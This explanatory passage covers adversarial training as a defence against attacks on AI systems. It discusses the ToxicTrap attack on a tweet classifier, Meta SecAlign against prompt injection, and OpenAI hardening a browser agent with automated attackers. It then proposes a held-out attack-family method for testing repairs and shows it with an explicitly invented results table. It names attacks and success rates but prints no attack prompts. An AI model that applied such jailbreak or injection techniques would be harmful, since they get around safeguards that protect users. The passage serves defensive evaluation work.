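Adding examples of known attacks to the training data is the simplest form of adversarial training. Bespalov and colleagues did this with the tweet classifier they had attacked with ToxicTrap. They retrained one copy on examples from ToxicTrap and another on examples from five other attacks, then ran ToxicTrap's full search again on both.

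| Training data | ToxicTrap's success rate | Average queries | Recall on ordinary test tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 48 | 0.71 |
| With examples from ToxicTrap | 11% | 75 | 0.72 |
| With examples from five other attacks | 6% | 78 | 0.64 |

The first repair cut ToxicTrap's success rate by more than four-fifths without lowering recall, which here is the share of tweets in each class labelled correctly, averaged over harmless, offensive and hateful tweets. The results also depended on details of the attack. A version of ToxicTrap that ranked words by deleting them instead of masking them still succeeded 22% of the time against a classifier trained on its own examples.

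The second repair worked even better against ToxicTrap, although the classifier had never seen ToxicTrap's examples. Bespalov and colleagues suggest that patterns shared by the attacks may explain this result. All six attacks make small changes to words or letters, so a euphemism or a coded insult would be a harder test of generalisation.

The second repair also made the classifier worse on unaltered tweets. The attack success rate can leave out part of this decline, because ToxicTrap starts only from toxic tweets that the classifier catches. If the repaired classifier misses a toxic tweet that hasn't been altered, that miss doesn't count as a successful attack.

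Training on fixed examples has done less well against stronger attackers. Meta SecAlign is a version of the Llama 3.3 70B model with extra training on examples of prompt injection. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, this training cut the success rate of the static template from 35% to 5%. The adaptive search still succeeded in 96% of scenarios, compared with 100% for the original model, but it needed a median of 37 queries instead of 14. In early experiments with chatbots, Sharma and colleagues also found that training on successful attacks didn't reliably carry over to other settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

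**Regenerating attacks during training**, as in self-play, is meant to keep the model from learning only a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues write that only this form of adversarial training has made image classifiers meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of attack included in training. A classifier trained against an attacker that can only misspell words, for example, may learn nothing about euphemisms.

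OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using an automated attacker to find weaknesses in a browser agent and patch them before criminals could exploit them. The company later trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, another automated attacker. The Fake Chain-of-Thought attack, which had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against the new model. OpenAI also reports that the model lost no general ability and did not become more robust by refusing legitimate requests.

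These tests used scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, but the attacks came from GPT-Red, which had also generated the attacks that GPT-5.6 was trained on. GPT-Red's own training had finished before it generated either set. GPT-5.6 may therefore have learned to recognise patterns in GPT-Red's attacks, though it also withstood the old human-written attacks that OpenAI replayed. A stricter test would be to train another attacker from scratch against GPT-5.6.

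The 95% and 10% figures also compare models several releases apart, so other improvements may account for some of the change. The fall is still large enough to show that developers can greatly weaken a whole class of attack. They haven't eliminated it, since up to a tenth of attempts may still work. The 0.05% is an average over attempts, so GPT-5.6 could fail much more often in a few scenarios.

### How to test a repair

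Replaying a reported bypass, such as the one Anthropic repaired in Fable 5, shows only whether that bypass still works. A better test of a moderation classifier would first sort known attacks into families by how they work. One family might replace letters with symbols, another use euphemisms, and a third hide abuse inside a story. The developer would then repair the classifier using every family but one, test it on the family left out, and repeat this for each family.

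Setting aside a random fifth of all the attacks, though much easier, would put near-copies of the same trick in both the training data and the test. The classifier would already have been trained on every trick in the test, even if not on the exact posts. For the same reason, the number of families matters more than the number of posts. A test with 10,000 posts from eight families provides only eight checks on whether resistance extends to an unfamiliar family.

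After each repair, the tester would adjust the threshold to keep the false-positive rate (the share of permitted posts that the classifier flags) the same as before. If that rate is 2%, a sample of 10,000 permitted posts measures it to within about 0.3 percentage points. The sample should include many harmless posts with odd spellings or reclaimed slurs, since a repair is most likely to cause new mistakes on those. The tester should also use different posts for setting the threshold and for reporting the results.

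New human attackers and an attack program that had no part in the repair would then try to beat the repaired classifier. They would be free to adapt, and a program that learns would restart its training on the repaired version. To measure the improvement, the tester would randomly assign people to either the old or the repaired version.

The following invented results show how such a test could distinguish two repairs.

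| Measure | Before repair | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported bypass gets through | Yes | No | No |
| Same disguise on other violating posts gets through | 80% | 75% | 5% |
| Disguises from families left out of the repair get through | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| Typical time for a new human tester to find a bypass | 2 hours | 2 hours | 9 hours |
| Typical number of queries for a new program | 150 | 160 | 400 |
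| Permitted posts flagged | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The owner could truthfully say that either repair fixed the reported bypass. But Repair A taught the classifier to recognise little more than the exact post, while Repair B stopped most uses of the disguise and made unrelated attacks somewhat harder. Results from both the automated program and the human testers matter, because a repair might stop one kind of attacker but barely affect the other.

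None of the repairs described above has passed a test like this. Sharma and colleagues held out techniques and limited false positives, but used fixed attacks. OpenAI used a strong automated attacker and checked for unnecessary refusals, but had already trained the model on attacks from that attacker. Bespalov and colleagues ran a new search on a classifier for abusive tweets, the closest of these cases to moderation, but they didn't hold the false-positive rate constant or try an unrelated kind of disguise.

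A held-out attack family is useful only while developers don't use its results to choose repairs. If they do, the classifier will gradually come to fit that family too, even if none of its posts enter the training data. The owner therefore needs to keep some families entirely hidden from the developers and replace them as testers find new ones.
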